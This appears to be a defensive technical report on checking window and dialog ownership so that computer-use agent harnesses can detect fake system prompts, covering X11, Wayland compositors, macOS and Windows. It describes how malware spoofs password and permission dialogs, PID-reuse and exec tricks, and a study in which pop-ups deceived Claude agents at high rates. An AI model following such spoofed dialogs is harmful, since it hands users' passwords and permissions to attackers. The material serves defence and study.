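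KDE did the same in Plasma 6.8, released on October 14, 2026 (KDE, *Plasma 6.8*, 2026). X11 applications still run through Xwayland (Linuxiac, *KDE Plasma 6.8 Released, Drops X11 Sessions After 30 Years of KDE*, 2026). The previous release, Plasma 6.7, still has an X11 session, which KDE promised to support into early 2027 (KDE, *going all in on a wayland future*, 2025).

*EX-11*, a post by the KDE developer Edmundson, reports that more than 95% of Plasma 6.6 users were already on Wayland rather than X11. The figure is about 76% if users of Plasma 5.27, an older version that did not use Wayland by default, are included. These numbers come from KDE's own metrics and do not cover other desktops.

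Some of those desktops are moving more slowly. *Next release of Cinnamon finally supports Wayland* (Holwerda, 2026) reported that the next version of Linux Mint's Cinnamon desktop would fully support both X11 and Wayland. The Mint 27 beta arrived in late November with X11 still the default for Cinnamon, according to *Linux Mint 27 brings Wayland to Cinnamon without retiring X11* (GeekRadar, 2026). *Xfce announces xfwl4, its new Wayland compositor* (Holwerda, 2026) explains that Xfce's developers decided to write a separate Wayland compositor to avoid introducing new faults for X11 users.

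Agent environments may keep X11 longer than personal computers do. Anthropic's reference setup uses a virtual X11 display, which does not need a desktop's X11 session. Xu ran tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-using agents, in an Ubuntu 22.04 virtual machine with X11 windows. Xu showed that a hidden window could appear in time to intercept a click. These two examples don't establish how common X11 is among agent environments, but builders might copy either setup. Virtual machine images also stay in use for years, and new desktop releases do not remove X11 from existing images.

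A builder should therefore check which session type the actual image runs, rather than rely on the distribution's current default. On a normal desktop login, the environment variable XDG_SESSION_TYPE gives the session type, though it may be missing in a container. A running X server does not prove that the session is X11, because a Wayland session may be running Xwayland. In that case, X11 queries cover only some of the windows on the screen.

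## Finding a window's owner under Wayland

In Wayland, the successor to X11, the compositor can identify the client behind each window. Unlike an X server, which lets any client look up a window's owner, it does not normally share this information with other clients. Most harnesses are ordinary clients, so they normally cannot get it from the compositor.

Under Wayland, the compositor does the work that X11 divides among a server, a window manager and a compositing program. It gives each client access only to what that client created. Through Wayland's core protocol, a client can't list other programs' windows, capture them or send them keystrokes, and it can't find out where its own windows are on the screen.

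This makes it harder for another client to record a password that the agent types. But it also means the harness can't match a click point to a window or the window to a process, which are two of the three links between a pixel and a program. Permission to take screenshots and send clicks doesn't restore either link. Qt's *find process for window*, a guide for software testers, labels its Linux instructions "not Wayland".

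The password manager KeePassXC has run into the same problem. Its auto-type feature must identify another program's window before typing a stored password into it. In *Support ext_foreign_toplevel_list_v1*, postix (2024) asked KDE to support a protocol for listing windows because auto-type worked only under X11. KDE's compositor, KWin, still lacked that protocol in version 6.7.

### Ways to get window information

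Several other interfaces report information about windows. Some include a PID, but most of these work on only one desktop. Many report the app_id, an application name that the client attaches to its own window. Desktops use it to choose an icon and group windows in the taskbar. A malicious application can set any app_id.

| Interface | What it reports | Who sets the values | Where it works in 2026 |
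|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign toplevel list | Title, app_id, window identifier | The client sets the title and app_id | Sway, Hyprland, COSMIC and niri, but not GNOME 51 or KWin 6.7 |
| Older wlroots window list | Title, app_id, state, parent window | The client sets the title and app_id | Sway and some other small compositors |
| Sway's control socket | PID, position, title, app_id, sandbox identity | The compositor supplies the PID and position | Sway |
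| KDE's window management protocol | PID, position, title, app_id | The compositor supplies the PID and position | KDE Plasma, for permitted programs |
| GNOME's GetWindows | Title, application ID, class, focus, size | The names come largely from the client | GNOME, for a few system components |
| GNOME Shell extension | PID, position and most other window data | The compositor supplies the PID and position | GNOME |
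| Treeland's window list | PID, title, app_id | The compositor supplies the PID | Treeland |
| Desktop portals | An image of the screen or a window | No field identifies the owner | Most desktops |
| Accessibility bus | Labels and types of elements, PID of the connection | The application writes the labels, and the bus supplies the PID | GNOME, KDE and some others, for applications that support it |

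Wayland's *Foreign toplevel list* describes the standard protocol for listing toplevels, which are ordinary application windows as opposed to menus or panels. The compositor never reuses a window's identifier, so a harness can tell whether it is still dealing with the same window. The protocol doesn't provide a PID, so the harness can't tell which program opened the window. Each compositor decides which clients may use the protocol. Wayland's *list and control opened apps* describes the older protocol, which can also maximise or close windows but doesn't provide a PID either.

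Sway, a compositor that arranges windows in tiles, provides much more information. Its manual describes a GET_TREE request that returns every application window with its PID and position. Sway also includes the identifier from the foreign toplevel list, so a harness can match windows between the two. Suppose process 4312 opens a fake password prompt and copies the app_id of the real authentication program. The foreign toplevel list contains only the copied name, but Sway's tree also includes PID 4312, which the harness can trace to a file in the downloads folder.

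The tree does not include everything on the screen. Sway's manual says that layers, which panels and overlays use, and X11 windows that the window manager doesn't manage can have keyboard focus without being in the tree. If a malicious application covers a trusted window with one of these, the harness will find the trusted window's PID. Sway reports a focus value of 0 when such a surface has the keyboard, and a harness should then refuse to type. This check would miss an overlay that accepts clicks without taking the keyboard.

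Sway's PIDs are also less reliable for X11 programs. The report *xwayland pid flatpak always wrong* found that Sway's tree listed the wrong PIDs for Flatpak programs running through Xwayland, although the PIDs for native Wayland windows were correct. Hyprland and niri report PIDs through their own control sockets, so a builder can write a similar check for them.

KDE's window management protocol sends a window's title and app_id, according to Wayland's *application windows management*. It also sends the window's position and a PID that the compositor sets, according to code documentation hosted by Servo, a browser engine project. KWin lets a program use this protocol only if the program's desktop file, which describes the application to the desktop, requests it by name. A builder can install such a file with the harness. A script that runs inside KWin can also read a window's PID.

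GNOME is more restrictive. Its description of GetWindows lists names, focus and size, but no PID or position. An older version of GNOME's code allowed only one caller, a component of the desktop portal, and rejected calls from other programs with an error. In *introspect*, Müllner (2019) added the application's Flatpak or Snap ID to the reply because the portal needed it.

A builder who needs more on GNOME can write a shell extension. It runs inside GNOME Shell, which is also the compositor, so it can read window positions and call the PID function that Müllner (2016) added. Because it can also do anything GNOME Shell can, it should do as little as possible, for example only take a point and return the PID of the window there. The harness can send the request over D-Bus, the message system that Linux desktop programs share. The harness should address it to GNOME Shell's own connection, because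 a malicious application might otherwise register the extension's service name first and answer in its place.

Treeland is the only compositor listed as supporting Wayland's *Treeland foreign toplevel manager v1*, which includes a PID but may change without notice. In 2026, the developers of Phosh, a graphical shell for phones, proposed what could be a more general solution, Wayland's *xx_linux_foreign_toplevel_pidfd_v1*. It would give each window in the foreign toplevel list a secure reference to its process. The proposal is still experimental, and no compositor is listed as supporting it.

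Desktop portals are services that ask the user before giving an application access to resources such as the screen. They are the usual way to capture the screen and send input on GNOME and KDE, so a harness may already use them. A portal provides the captured image with its size and sometimes its position, but does not identify which program drew each part.

The accessibility bus is a separate D-Bus connection on which applications describe their windows to screen readers. D-Bus can report the PID behind each connection, so the harness doesn't have to trust the application's name. The harness still has to match each description to the right pixels. Under Wayland, applications can't get their windows' screen positions, so the harness may have to match by title alone, and two programs can use the same title. A malicious application can also stay off the bus.

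### The compositor's own lookup

The PIDs in the table are only as good as the compositor's own information. A client reaches the compositor through a Unix socket, a channel between processes on the same machine, and the kernel records which process opened the connection. The compositor can then look up the program in three steps:

1. It reads the socket's credentials, which contain the PID and the user's ID.
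2. It opens the directory that Linux keeps for that process, such as /proc/4312.
3. It follows the link named exe in that directory to the program's executable file.

The client can't simply write a false PID, as it can in an X11 property. But Wayland developers have found problems with each step. *A security context implementation for authenticating and/or authorizing clients*, a discussion about Weston, Wayland's reference compositor, points out that a process can hand its open connection to another, and the compositor will still see the first process's PID.

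The original process can then exit, and Linux can give its PID to an unrelated program. If the compositor looks up the PID after that, it will find the wrong executable. Haitzler (2021), in *Proxying Wayland for security*, thought this could happen only in the short interval before the compositor noticed that the connection had closed. The Wayland developer Simon Ser replied that a hostile program can keep the connection open and wait for a trusted program to receive the old PID. Engelhardt (2021) raised a similar objection, and Haitzler accepted that the attack would work.

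The third problem is that a Linux process can replace the program it is running while keeping its PID and open connections. McVittie (2016), in *Collaboration on standard Wayland protocol extensions*, calls the /proc lookup "a trap" for this reason. A hostile program can send a request, then replace itself with a trusted program before the compositor handles the request. The compositor finds the trusted executable and allows the hostile program's request. McVittie knew of a set of D-Bus patches for Maemo, a phone operating system, that had this flaw.

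A fake prompt can mislead a harness in the same way as under X11. Reading the executable twice would catch a change between the readings, but not one before the first.

Even the right executable path may be weak evidence. According to the Weston discussion, a malicious program running as the user can replace any executable that user can write to. A path in a system directory that only an administrator can change is stronger evidence. But many desktop tools are scripts, and for those the link points to an interpreter such as Python rather than the script.

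### KWin's executable check

KDE's experience shows how easily such a check can go wrong. *Allow blacklisting some wayland interfaces* (apol, 2019) made KWin restrict certain protocols, including those for listing windows and faking input. KWin found the client's executable, looked for its desktop file, and allowed only those restricted protocols that the file named.

Programs in containers complicated the comparison, because the same path can lead to different files inside and outside a container. KWin looked up the path from the client's side to account for this. Fabian Vogt, a reviewer, tested the method with a program in a Docker container and found that KWin was comparing the client's executable with itself, so the two always matched even though the host had a different file at that path.

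Vogt also pointed out that an attacker might not need to fake anything, since it could start the real trusted program and misuse it. Vogt concluded that comparing executables was "completely flawed" and could only prevent accidental use of a protocol. The check also blocked legitimate software, including KDE's own portal component. *Bypass wayland interface blacklisting* (Vogt, 2019) turned the check off in a package for the openSUSE distribution.

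KDE's source code from 2024 still contains a version of the check. It identifies a client by its sandbox application ID if it has one, and by its executable path otherwise. A builder can rely on the check to keep well-behaved programs away from the window list, but should assume that a malicious application running as the user can get the same access as the harness.

### What SO_PEERPIDFD fixes

Linux 6.5 added SO_PEERPIDFD, which gives the compositor a pidfd instead of a PID. A pidfd refers to one particular process. If that process exits and another receives its PID, the pidfd does not refer to the new process.

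The draft change *add wl_client_get_pidfd* would make this available through Wayland's standard server library. It also describes how to look up a process safely. The compositor first reads what it needs from /proc, then uses the pidfd to check that the original process still exists. If it does, its PID can't have passed to another process during the lookup. A compositor can already do this without the library change by getting the client's socket and requesting the pidfd itself.

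At first, the kernel returned an error if the process that opened the connection had already exited and been reaped. Brauner's *Merge patch series "net, pidfs* describes a later change that returns a pidfd even then, so that programs have a stable reference to pass on. Either way, the process that opened the connection is gone, so the harness should treat the owner as unknown, even if the window is still open.

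Other Linux components have adopted pidfds. *Use PID FD if available from SO_PEERPIDFD, and return it via GetConnectionCredentials()* added them to D-Bus, so a harness can also get one for an application on the accessibility bus. Boccassi's *polkitd* changed polkit, the service that decides whether a program may perform an administrative action, to store a pidfd instead of a PID. A talk in the *PID FDs* (2024) session at the Linux Plumbers Conference also listed systemd, which starts and supervises most programs on a typical Linux system, as an adopter.

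A pidfd solves only the problem of process ID reuse. It still refers to the process that opened the connection, even if another process now uses that connection, and it stays valid when the original process switches to a different program. Ser had asked kernel developers for the feature in *SO_PEERCRED and pidfd*, with the example of a compositor that lets only a trusted screenshot program capture the screen. Biederman (2020) objected that a process can change where its exe link leads, so even safe access to the link would not show which program was running. Ser had tried to replace the link and got an error, and asked how else a process could change it.

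Wick points out in *On the Usefulness of SO_PEERPIDFD* that even when the compositor has the right process, it has no standard way to find out which application that process belongs to. Flatpak puts a file in each sandbox that the application can't change, and the compositor can use this file to find the application's details. Snap, another packaging system, needs a different lookup, and Wick knew of almost no way to identify applications run under the sandboxing tool Firejail. Compositor developers would have to support each system separately.

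### Identity from the sandbox

Wayland's security-context protocol avoids the lookup. The program that creates the sandbox, known as the sandbox engine, tells the compositor which application is inside. For a Flatpak application, it works like this:

1. Flatpak creates a new socket and asks the compositor to accept connections on it.
2. It gives the compositor the engine's name, org.flatpak, together with an application ID and an ID for this run of the application.
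3. It commits these values, after which it can't change them.
4. It makes the new socket available inside the sandbox and keeps the ordinary Wayland socket out.
5. When the application connects, the compositor attaches the three values to the connection.

The application doesn't supply any of these values. If a sandboxed game opens a window with the app_id of a password manager, the compositor still has the game's sandbox ID. PID reuse doesn't affect this identity, because it comes from the socket the client used. Sway includes these values in its window tree under different names from the client's app_id, so a harness on Sway can compare them with the app_id.

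According to Wayland's *Security context*, compositors should not let a sandboxed client create another security context, since it might use one to gain more access. KWin follows this rule. As of December 2025, KWin, Sway, COSMIC, Hyprland and niri supported the security context protocol, but Weston and GNOME's mutter did not.

The protocol does not cover ordinary programs, which connect through the normal socket and have no sandbox ID. An ID also doesn't always prove that an application came from a sandbox, because unsandboxed clients can usually use the protocol too. A malicious one could create a context and give itself a trusted application's ID. A compositor may reject values that don't match the sandbox's other records, but a builder should test this before relying on it.

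An application's ID does not prove who published it, because a package's developer chooses the ID and users can add Flatpak sources or build packages themselves. The harness should therefore check which source the application was installed from as well as its ID. With both, the sandbox identity is good evidence about sandboxed applications, provided no hostile program is running outside a sandbox.

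In October 2025, Wick proposed a simpler arrangement in *SO_PEERPIDFD Gets More Useful*. Linux puts every process in a control group, or cgroup, and now lets programs attach their own data to these groups. A sandbox engine could create a group for each application and store the same three values there. The compositor would get the client's pidfd, use it to find the client's group and read the values, regardless of which engine had started the application. Wick thinks this could replace the separate sockets.

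Sandbox engines would first have to write the data. The method would also share the existing protocol's limit, because a program outside a sandbox can often change the user's own cgroups, so it could probably label itself.

### Whether one user's programs can be separated

Some developers doubt that compositors should try to distinguish unsandboxed programs at all. The Weston discussion suggests that isolating a user "essentially from itself may be an ill-defined problem". Linux traditionally gives all of a user's programs the same rights. A malicious program can change the files that others load at startup, and on some systems it can attach to them as a debugger. LinuxSecurity's *GNOME 50* says that Wayland "shuts that down completely", referring to programs spying on one another, but this is an overstatement because Wayland blocks spying only through the display server.

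In the KWin dispute, one developer used this argument to defend the executable check, saying it should not be presented as protection against unsandboxed code running as the user. Vogt answered that the check could also fail against sandboxed programs, the ones it was supposed to stop.

The Weston discussion mentions that running every untrusted application in a container, and trusting everything outside, would make the aim clearer. An ownership check would then only have to tell the containers apart. This suits a machine set up for an agent, where the builder decides what runs outside the containers, better than a personal computer, where people also install programs without a sandbox.

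McVittie recommends security labels instead. Linux security modules such as SELinux and AppArmor can label a process according to its executable and restrict what it may do. The compositor can read this label from the connection. The label changes only as the system's policy allows, so the program can't choose its own. But mainstream distributions run most desktop programs with the same broad label, so a builder would have to write a policy that gives the authentication program a separate one.

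Brandon Sloane, whose employer builds systems with unusual security requirements, proposed a way to apply such policies inside any Wayland compositor. The policy that already covers files, devices and the network could then cover windows too. Ross (2025), in *Wayland Security Modules*, replied by pointing to arguments in an earlier discussion for building this into one particular compositor, and to work that had begun in COSMIC.

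These projects show that separation is possible if the whole system enforces it, not only the compositor. On an ordinary desktop, the PID the compositor reports can still be used to detect a malicious application that opens its own window and makes no effort to hide. A match with a trusted program is much weaker evidence, and a harness should not release a stored password based on a match alone.

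### Dialogs that the compositor draws

The compositor can also draw on the screen itself, without any client. GNOME does this for its most important prompts. When a program requests permission from polkit to do something as administrator, polkit calls an authentication agent to get the user's password. On GNOME, that agent is part of the compositor, GNOME Shell, which draws the prompt. GNOME Shell also draws the lock screen and the usual prompt to unlock the user's stored passwords.

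The real authentication prompt is therefore not a client window, so it has no app_id and does not appear in the window list. On a standard GNOME desktop, any window titled "Authentication Required" in that list is not GNOME's own prompt, and the agent should not type the user's password into it. The harness can apply this rule without a PID or a signature.

A hit test that checks only client windows can reject the real prompt. When the prompt opens in front of a browser, the browser's window is still in the list and its rectangle may contain the click point, so the harness would attribute the prompt to the browser. A shell extension can avoid this by finding the topmost element at that point, including those that GNOME Shell draws, before it looks for a client window.

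GNOME Shell draws notifications whose text and buttons come from applications, so something it draws is not necessarily a message from the system. A malicious application could send a notification that asks the agent to authorise a change, and that notification would not be in the window list. Shell extensions can also draw anything, and the user's own extensions are in the home directory, where a malicious application may be able to add one. The harness should check which kind of element it has found and which extensions are running.

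An agent can normally see GNOME's polkit prompt in a capture of the whole screen and type into it through the portal, which it can't do with a prompt on the Windows secure desktop. A malicious application can trigger a genuine polkit prompt, so the harness should leave the prompt to the user unless the agent's task explains the request.

*Authorized clients*, by a KDE developer, describes KDE's compositor and desktop shell as separate processes. KDE's authentication agent, polkit-kde-authentication-agent-1, is also a separate program, and its prompt is an ordinary client window, so the GNOME rule would reject every genuine prompt on KDE. The harness instead has to get the window's PID and check that it leads to the agent's executable in its system directory. This check has all the weaknesses of the PID lookup. Sway has no authentication agent of its own, so users install one, and its prompt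 is normally a client window too.

KDE's lock screen is also a client, but KWin's source code shows that KWin creates the connection itself and passes one end to the lock screen program. KWin can therefore recognise the lock screen by its connection without looking up a PID, even if another program copies its appearance and app_id. Weston sets up connections in the same way for a few special clients. A builder who controls the compositor could start the authentication agent this way too, and would then have to protect only the agent's executable and the files it loads.

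## How malicious applications imitate system dialogs

A malicious application can put a fake system dialog on the screen by drawing it in its own window, getting a trusted program to display the application's text, or running its code inside a trusted program. The dialog may look the same to the agent in all three cases, but the ownership record differs.

| | The application's own window | Attacker's text in a trusted program's window | Attacker's code in a trusted program |
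|---|---|---|---|
| Windows example | A copy of the system's credential window | A message box from a script host | A prompt from code injected into File Explorer |
| macOS example | A password window from a fake updater | A dialog from AppleScript | A script run through a hijacked Apple component |
| Linux example | A copy of the desktop's authentication prompt | A password box from a dialog tool | A prompt from a library loaded into a genuine application |
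| Recorded owner | The malicious application | The trusted program | The trusted program |
| What a correct check establishes | The dialog is fake | Which program displays the text, but not who wrote it | Which program the attacker has taken over, but not that anyone has |

### A fake in the application's own window

Microsoft found a fake password prompt in a campaign by Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean group that mainly targets finance and cryptocurrency firms. The attackers pose as recruiters, arrange a technical interview and persuade the target to open a supposed Zoom update. The file downloads an application named systemupdate.app, which displays the prompt. Microsoft considers it visually indistinguishable from a real one. The application checks the password against the Mac's account records and sends it to the attackers. A second application, softwareupdate.app, then displays a message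 that the update is complete.

A model that reads only the screen has little reason to doubt either window. Checking ownership makes the fake password prompt much easier to detect, because macOS uses SecurityAgent to ask for an administrator's password. The harness would trace the prompt to systemupdate.app, which cannot meet a code requirement that the program be SecurityAgent, signed by Apple.

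The same method works on Windows and Linux. *Managing Authorisation and Authentication UIs in a Wayland-Based Linux* (2014), an article on the developers' site mupuf.org, notes that any Windows program can apparently imitate the look of an elevation prompt, and gives the password manager KeePass as an example. On Linux, a program can copy polkit's prompt. On GNOME, the copy can be identified because it appears in the window list, but on KDE the harness has to trace the copy's process ID (PID).

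### Trusted programs that display an attacker's text

Some macOS password stealers display dialogs with a command in AppleScript, Apple's language for automating applications, rather than drawing them directly. Objective-See, a Mac security site, published part of one stealer's script, which displays a message that an application wants to install a helper.

When osascript, Apple's tool for running scripts, displays a fake system dialog, the window belongs to an Apple-signed program, so a code requirement must name SecurityAgent to reject it. A script can also tell another application to display the dialog, if the user has allowed it to control that application. The window's recorded owner may then be a familiar program such as Finder.

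Sapphire Sleet's Zoom file is a script that opens in Apple's Script Editor. The visible part contains harmless-looking update instructions, and thousands of blank lines separate them from the malicious code. The script also starts Apple's real software update tool with an invalid option, so a genuine Apple process runs but installs nothing. A harness that looked for a running updater to confirm what the screen shows would find one.

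On Windows, scripts can display message boxes and forms through hosts such as PowerShell, whose executables carry Microsoft's signature. On Linux, Zenity and KDialog let shell scripts show dialogs, including password boxes. Distributions install both tools in system directories, so they pass a check of the file's location.

Interpreters cause the same confusion when a script requests data directly. The 2014 article reports that GNOME Keyring, which stores passwords, could identify a Python script as the Python interpreter. The article recommends giving an interpreter a privilege only if the system can safely identify the code the interpreter is running.

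The harness could try to identify the script from the interpreter's command line, but there may be no file to inspect. A Microsoft report on password stealers describes three macOS campaigns, and in two of them the initial code goes from the network to an interpreter without first being saved to disk. It is safer to leave script hosts, interpreters and dialog tools off the list of programs allowed to request a password. This will block some legitimate scripts, such as those from a company's technical support staff, but the harness can refer their prompts to the user.

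The system's own prompts are harder for a builder to exclude, and they may also contain another program's text. *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2012) describes CredUI, a credential window that Windows displays at an application's request. Outlook, for example, can use it when the user needs to sign in again.

An application that calls CredUI can supply the prompt's message and, unlike one that uses Apple's authorisation system, receive the password. A malicious application can therefore collect passwords through a genuine CredUI window. Even if the harness traces the window to a Windows component, that doesn't show which program will receive the password. An agent should leave these prompts to the user unless the harness can establish which program made the request.

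An attacker may also be able to change the wording of a genuine prompt by tampering with the files it loads. The 2014 article warns that a malicious application could replace a translation file so that a dangerous permission sounds harmless. A custom visual theme could hide the requesting application's name and insert other text. In both cases, the window would still belong to the genuine program.

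### Notifications under another program's name

One program sends a notification and another draws it. On Windows, the system draws the pop-up, so the window belongs to a Windows component regardless of which application sent the notification.

In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, Raymond Chen (2023) answers a vulnerability report about notification pop-ups. To send notifications, a desktop program registers with its application user model ID, which the taskbar also uses. According to the report, a malicious program could register with another application's ID and receive the user's clicks on the real application's notifications. The demonstration used such a click to open Notepad.

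When an agent clicks a password manager's notification and a sign-in window opens, the window may belong to a malicious program even if the notification was genuine. The harness therefore has to check the window's owner separately.

As on GNOME, applications write the text of their notifications. A harness can let an agent read a notification that a download has finished, but it should not treat one as permission to enter a password or change a security setting.

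### CVE-2025-31250

macOS had a more serious version of this problem in its permission prompts. Noah Gregory, who discovered the flaw, explains on wts.dev that a malicious application could make macOS display a real prompt with another application's name. If the user clicked "Allow", the permission could go to a third application.

The fault was in tccd, TCC's background process. A request to tccd could identify an application in two fields. The process took the name shown in the prompt from one field and gave the permission to the application in the other, without checking that both fields identified the same application.

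A malicious application could wait until the user opened Voice Memos and then trigger a microphone prompt that names Voice Memos. The request would seem reasonable, but clicking "Allow" could give the malicious application access to the microphone. Gregory points out that a macOS application can often see which program is in front, so it can time the prompt to be convincing.

An ownership check could not have detected this, because the window, its owner and the owner's signature were genuine. Only the application's name was false. An agent might even find that name reassuring, because it had just opened Voice Memos for its task.

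The flaw worked only if the user clicked "Allow", and only for some permissions, though these included the camera and microphone. An application could also fake requests for access to particular folders, but other file protections made those less useful. Permission to control another application did not appear in System Settings afterwards, so the user could not withdraw it there.

Apple's *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.5* (May 12, 2025) lists the fix and credits Gregory. It describes the flaw as "an information disclosure issue" that might let an app access sensitive user data. The entry does not mention a misleading prompt, so someone searching the notes for fake dialogs could easily miss it.

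Apple released updates for two older versions of macOS on the same day, but they did not include the fix. Gregory's demonstration still worked on macOS Sonoma 14.7.6, and Apple confirmed that it would not fix the flaw in Sonoma or Ventura. A harness that relies on the name in a permission prompt should therefore check the macOS version when it starts.

Gregory found that Sequoia 15.5 silently discards the malicious requests. He also notes that Apple's Endpoint Security framework, an interface for security software, now reports changes to the permission database. Security software could use these reports to tell the user which application has just received a permission. The warning would come after the user's click, but soon enough to withdraw the permission.

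The same Apple update fixed a Safari flaw, CVE-2025-31266, that could let a website fake the domain name in a pop-up window's title. That window also belonged to the genuine browser. According to the 2014 article, at least in 2009, a program on OS X could similarly choose the application name and permission description in an authorisation dialog.

### Attacker code inside a trusted program

The 2014 article covers two ways to run hostile code inside a genuine Linux application. An attacker can make the application load an extra library when it starts, or use the system's debugging interface to change it while it runs. A fake prompt opened by that application will have the correct PID and executable path. The article describes these attacks as very hard to defend against.

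On Windows, programs at the same integrity level can often inject code into each other. Chen's 2023 reply gives File Explorer as a target. An attacker who injected code into it could create false notifications, suppress real ones or change their text.

Apple's restrictions make this harder on macOS, but they have failed before. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-51019* (2025) describes CVE-2025-43530, a flaw that allowed abuse of the system's trust in parts of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. It affected macOS 26 before version 26.2, Sequoia before 15.7.3 and Sonoma before 14.8.3. The entry rates its severity 5.5 out of 10.

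The researcher Mickey Jin, quoted in Underhill's *macOS Flaw Enables Silent Bypass of Apple Privacy Controls* (2026), says an attacker could run any AppleScript file and send commands to any process, including Finder. This bypassed the privacy permissions completely. UZCERT's *Bypassing TCC Protection in macOS* describes a technique that loaded malicious code into Apple's own programs without administrator rights. The system could not distinguish a genuine Apple process from a compromised one.

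A harness on an unpatched Mac could make the same mistake. The builder can set a minimum macOS version and have the harness withhold stored passwords on older versions. This takes little effort and protects against known flaws, though not unknown ones.

The password stealers described here deceived people with an ordinary window or an AppleScript dialog, and none needed to inject code into a trusted program. Attackers may have more reason to use injection if ownership checks become common, but injection takes more work and often depends on a flaw that the vendor can fix.

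### What a fake prompt gains

The 2014 article distinguishes authorisation, in which the user allows an action, from authentication, in which the user enters a password. If a malicious application fakes an authorisation prompt, a click on "Authorise" goes only to that application, so the operating system grants no permission. If the application fakes a password prompt, it receives a password that works elsewhere. The article therefore treats fake authorisation prompts as a nuisance and fake password prompts as a serious threat.

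The first half of this argument is too optimistic for a desktop agent, because the agent may follow the dialog's instructions elsewhere. Suppose a fake prompt contains instructions to open System Settings, give "System Helper" permission to control the Mac and then click "Continue". The last click gains the attacker nothing, but if the agent follows the other instructions, it gives the malicious application a real permission through a genuine Apple window.

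An ownership check would accept the settings window and detect the fake dialog only when the agent tried to click "Continue", after it had already changed the setting. Once a harness identifies a fake dialog, it should stop the task and tell the user, because blocking one click does not remove the dialog's instructions from the model's context.

The campaigns in Microsoft's report on password stealers use a method called ClickFix, which tricks people into running a harmful command themselves. Websites and blog posts offer help with a problem, such as a full disk, and tell the reader to paste a command into Terminal. The command then downloads the malware. From version 26.4, macOS warns users who paste a potentially malicious command into Terminal, but the warning may not appear when an agent types the command.

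The argument also does not cover real authorisation prompts that mislead the user. With CVE-2025-31250, clicking "Allow" on such a prompt granted a real permission, but to an application the user had not meant to approve.

A malicious application that obtains the user's password can use it to gain additional privileges. In one of the campaigns Microsoft describes, the malware uses the password to get administrator rights and install a background program that runs with full system privileges every time the Mac starts. It also copies the databases in which macOS keeps saved passwords.

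These programs make sure the password works. SHub Stealer, another of the programs in Microsoft's report, checks the password on the Mac before reporting success to the attackers. A harness therefore cannot test a suspicious prompt by entering a wrong password, since both real prompts and malware can reject it. Sophos reports in *Why AMOS matters* that the stealer AMOS commonly repeats its prompt until the victim provides the password. Netskope's *macOS ClickFix Campaign* describes a fake prompt that the user cannot close and that uses the standard macOS icons stored on the computer.

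A person may eventually enter their password just to get rid of the window, and an agent has a similar incentive if the window blocks its task. The harness should refuse every attempt to enter a password there, however often the prompt returns. It should also limit how many times the model can try to close the window before the user has to take over.

The 2014 article suggests that a genuine password prompt display a secret known only to the user and the system, so that a fake without it would be easy to recognise. If an agent uses the desktop, the secret would also appear in its screenshots, and anyone who could read them could copy it into a fake. The secret would be useless on an ordinary X11 desktop, where other clients can capture the screen. It could help under Wayland if no untrusted program has permission to capture the screen or can read the harness's stored images.

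Chen's reply to the notification report questions whether fakes by local programs matter at all. The attacker in that report is already running a program as the user. That program can intercept clicks on a notification and do something else instead, or start harmful programs without waiting for a click. Chen concludes that using another application's notification ID gives the attacker no new power.

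That is a good reason not to treat the report as a serious flaw in Windows. It is less reassuring when an agent is involved, because a malicious program might use a misleading notification to get the agent to use access that the program itself lacks. This is known as the confused deputy problem.

Chen's examples show that a narrow fix, such as having Windows verify every notification ID, would achieve little because the malicious program could still intercept the click. A builder gains more by restricting what an agent may do in response to any notification.

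### How often people are deceived

In 2012, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues measured how many people would type their computer password into a fake system window on a web page. They recruited 504 people online, supposedly to review three games. The first two were real games on unrelated sites. The researchers secretly controlled the third site, which told visitors they needed to install Microsoft's Silverlight or Apple's QuickTime, except in one Windows version that said only that the game was loading. A fake password window then appeared within the page.

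The researchers could not legally test the passwords on participants' computers, and they expected some people to deny having entered a real one. At first, the page sent the researchers only the number of characters in the password. They then asked participants whether the password was genuine. Anyone who said no had to let the researchers see it, admit that it was real, or give another reason to keep it private. In total, 95 people, nearly one in five, admitted to entering a genuine password.

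| Fake window | Participants | Admitted entering a real password |
|---|---|---|
| Windows elevation prompt | 192 | 57 (29.7%) |
| Windows CredUI prompt, browser maximised | 93 | 17 (18.3%) |
| macOS password prompt after a fake installation window | 101 | 8 (7.9%) |
| macOS password prompt alone | 92 | 4 (4.4%) |

The lower macOS figures do not show that Mac users were harder to deceive, because the researchers had put more work into the Windows imitations and the two groups saw requests to install different software. About a quarter of the people assigned to see the macOS installation window first never reached the password prompt.

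Removing or disabling the buttons that closed the window did not significantly change how often people entered real passwords. They did so in 20% of those trials and 18% of the others, although the missing buttons made some participants suspicious.

A second experiment retested one version of the Windows elevation prompt on 199 people. Of the participants, 41 (21%) admitted entering a real password, and another 63 (32%) said they had suspected password theft. The other 95, almost half, reported neither.

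Many people in the first experiment also avoided the attack for unrelated reasons. Of those who explained why they did not enter a password, 58.7% were worried about the software and 48.6% about password theft. Half did not know which password to enter. One participant wrote, "If I had known the password, I probably would have entered it."

People who detected the fake often noticed flaws in the drawing, such as a missing user name or a macOS window that was not in the centre of the screen. One Mac user instead opened Exposé, which spreads out all open windows, and saw that the prompt existed only inside the browser. This was in effect a manual check of window ownership, which better graphics would not have defeated.

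The experiment tested web pages, which can draw only inside the browser. A malicious application can put its window in the centre of the screen, dim everything else and fill in the user's name. People might therefore find its fake dialog more convincing, but the experiment did not measure this. The study also used operating systems from 2012 and relied on people to admit that their passwords were real, so its percentages are not estimates for current computers.

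### How often agents are deceived

Ding and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Opus with pop-ups, using a model to write a misleading message for each task. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the trusting option in at least one of three runs, so the success rates of 94% for Sonnet and 44% for Opus are shares of tasks, not of individual runs.

As a group, six open-weight models did no better than Sonnet, and attacks on them succeeded 92% to 100% of the time. Ding and colleagues also tested systems in which one model plans the task and another operates the screen. Across all types of attack, Sonnet was less safe in these systems than alone. But on pop-ups, the four systems that used Sonnet to operate the screen failed on 86% to 94% of tasks, no worse than Sonnet alone.

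The gap between Sonnet and Opus was larger for pop-ups than for any other type of attack. Opus reasoned about where a pop-up had come from and in one case, with only the picture to go on, concluded that it was "NOT a legitimate Chrome dialog".

Telling the models to be careful helped only partly. The test used 50 tasks on which Opus had behaved unsafely in all three runs. With a safety instruction added, Opus still failed on half of them, and Sonnet on 84%. Not all of the tasks involved pop-ups, but the result supports enforcing the password rule in the harness.

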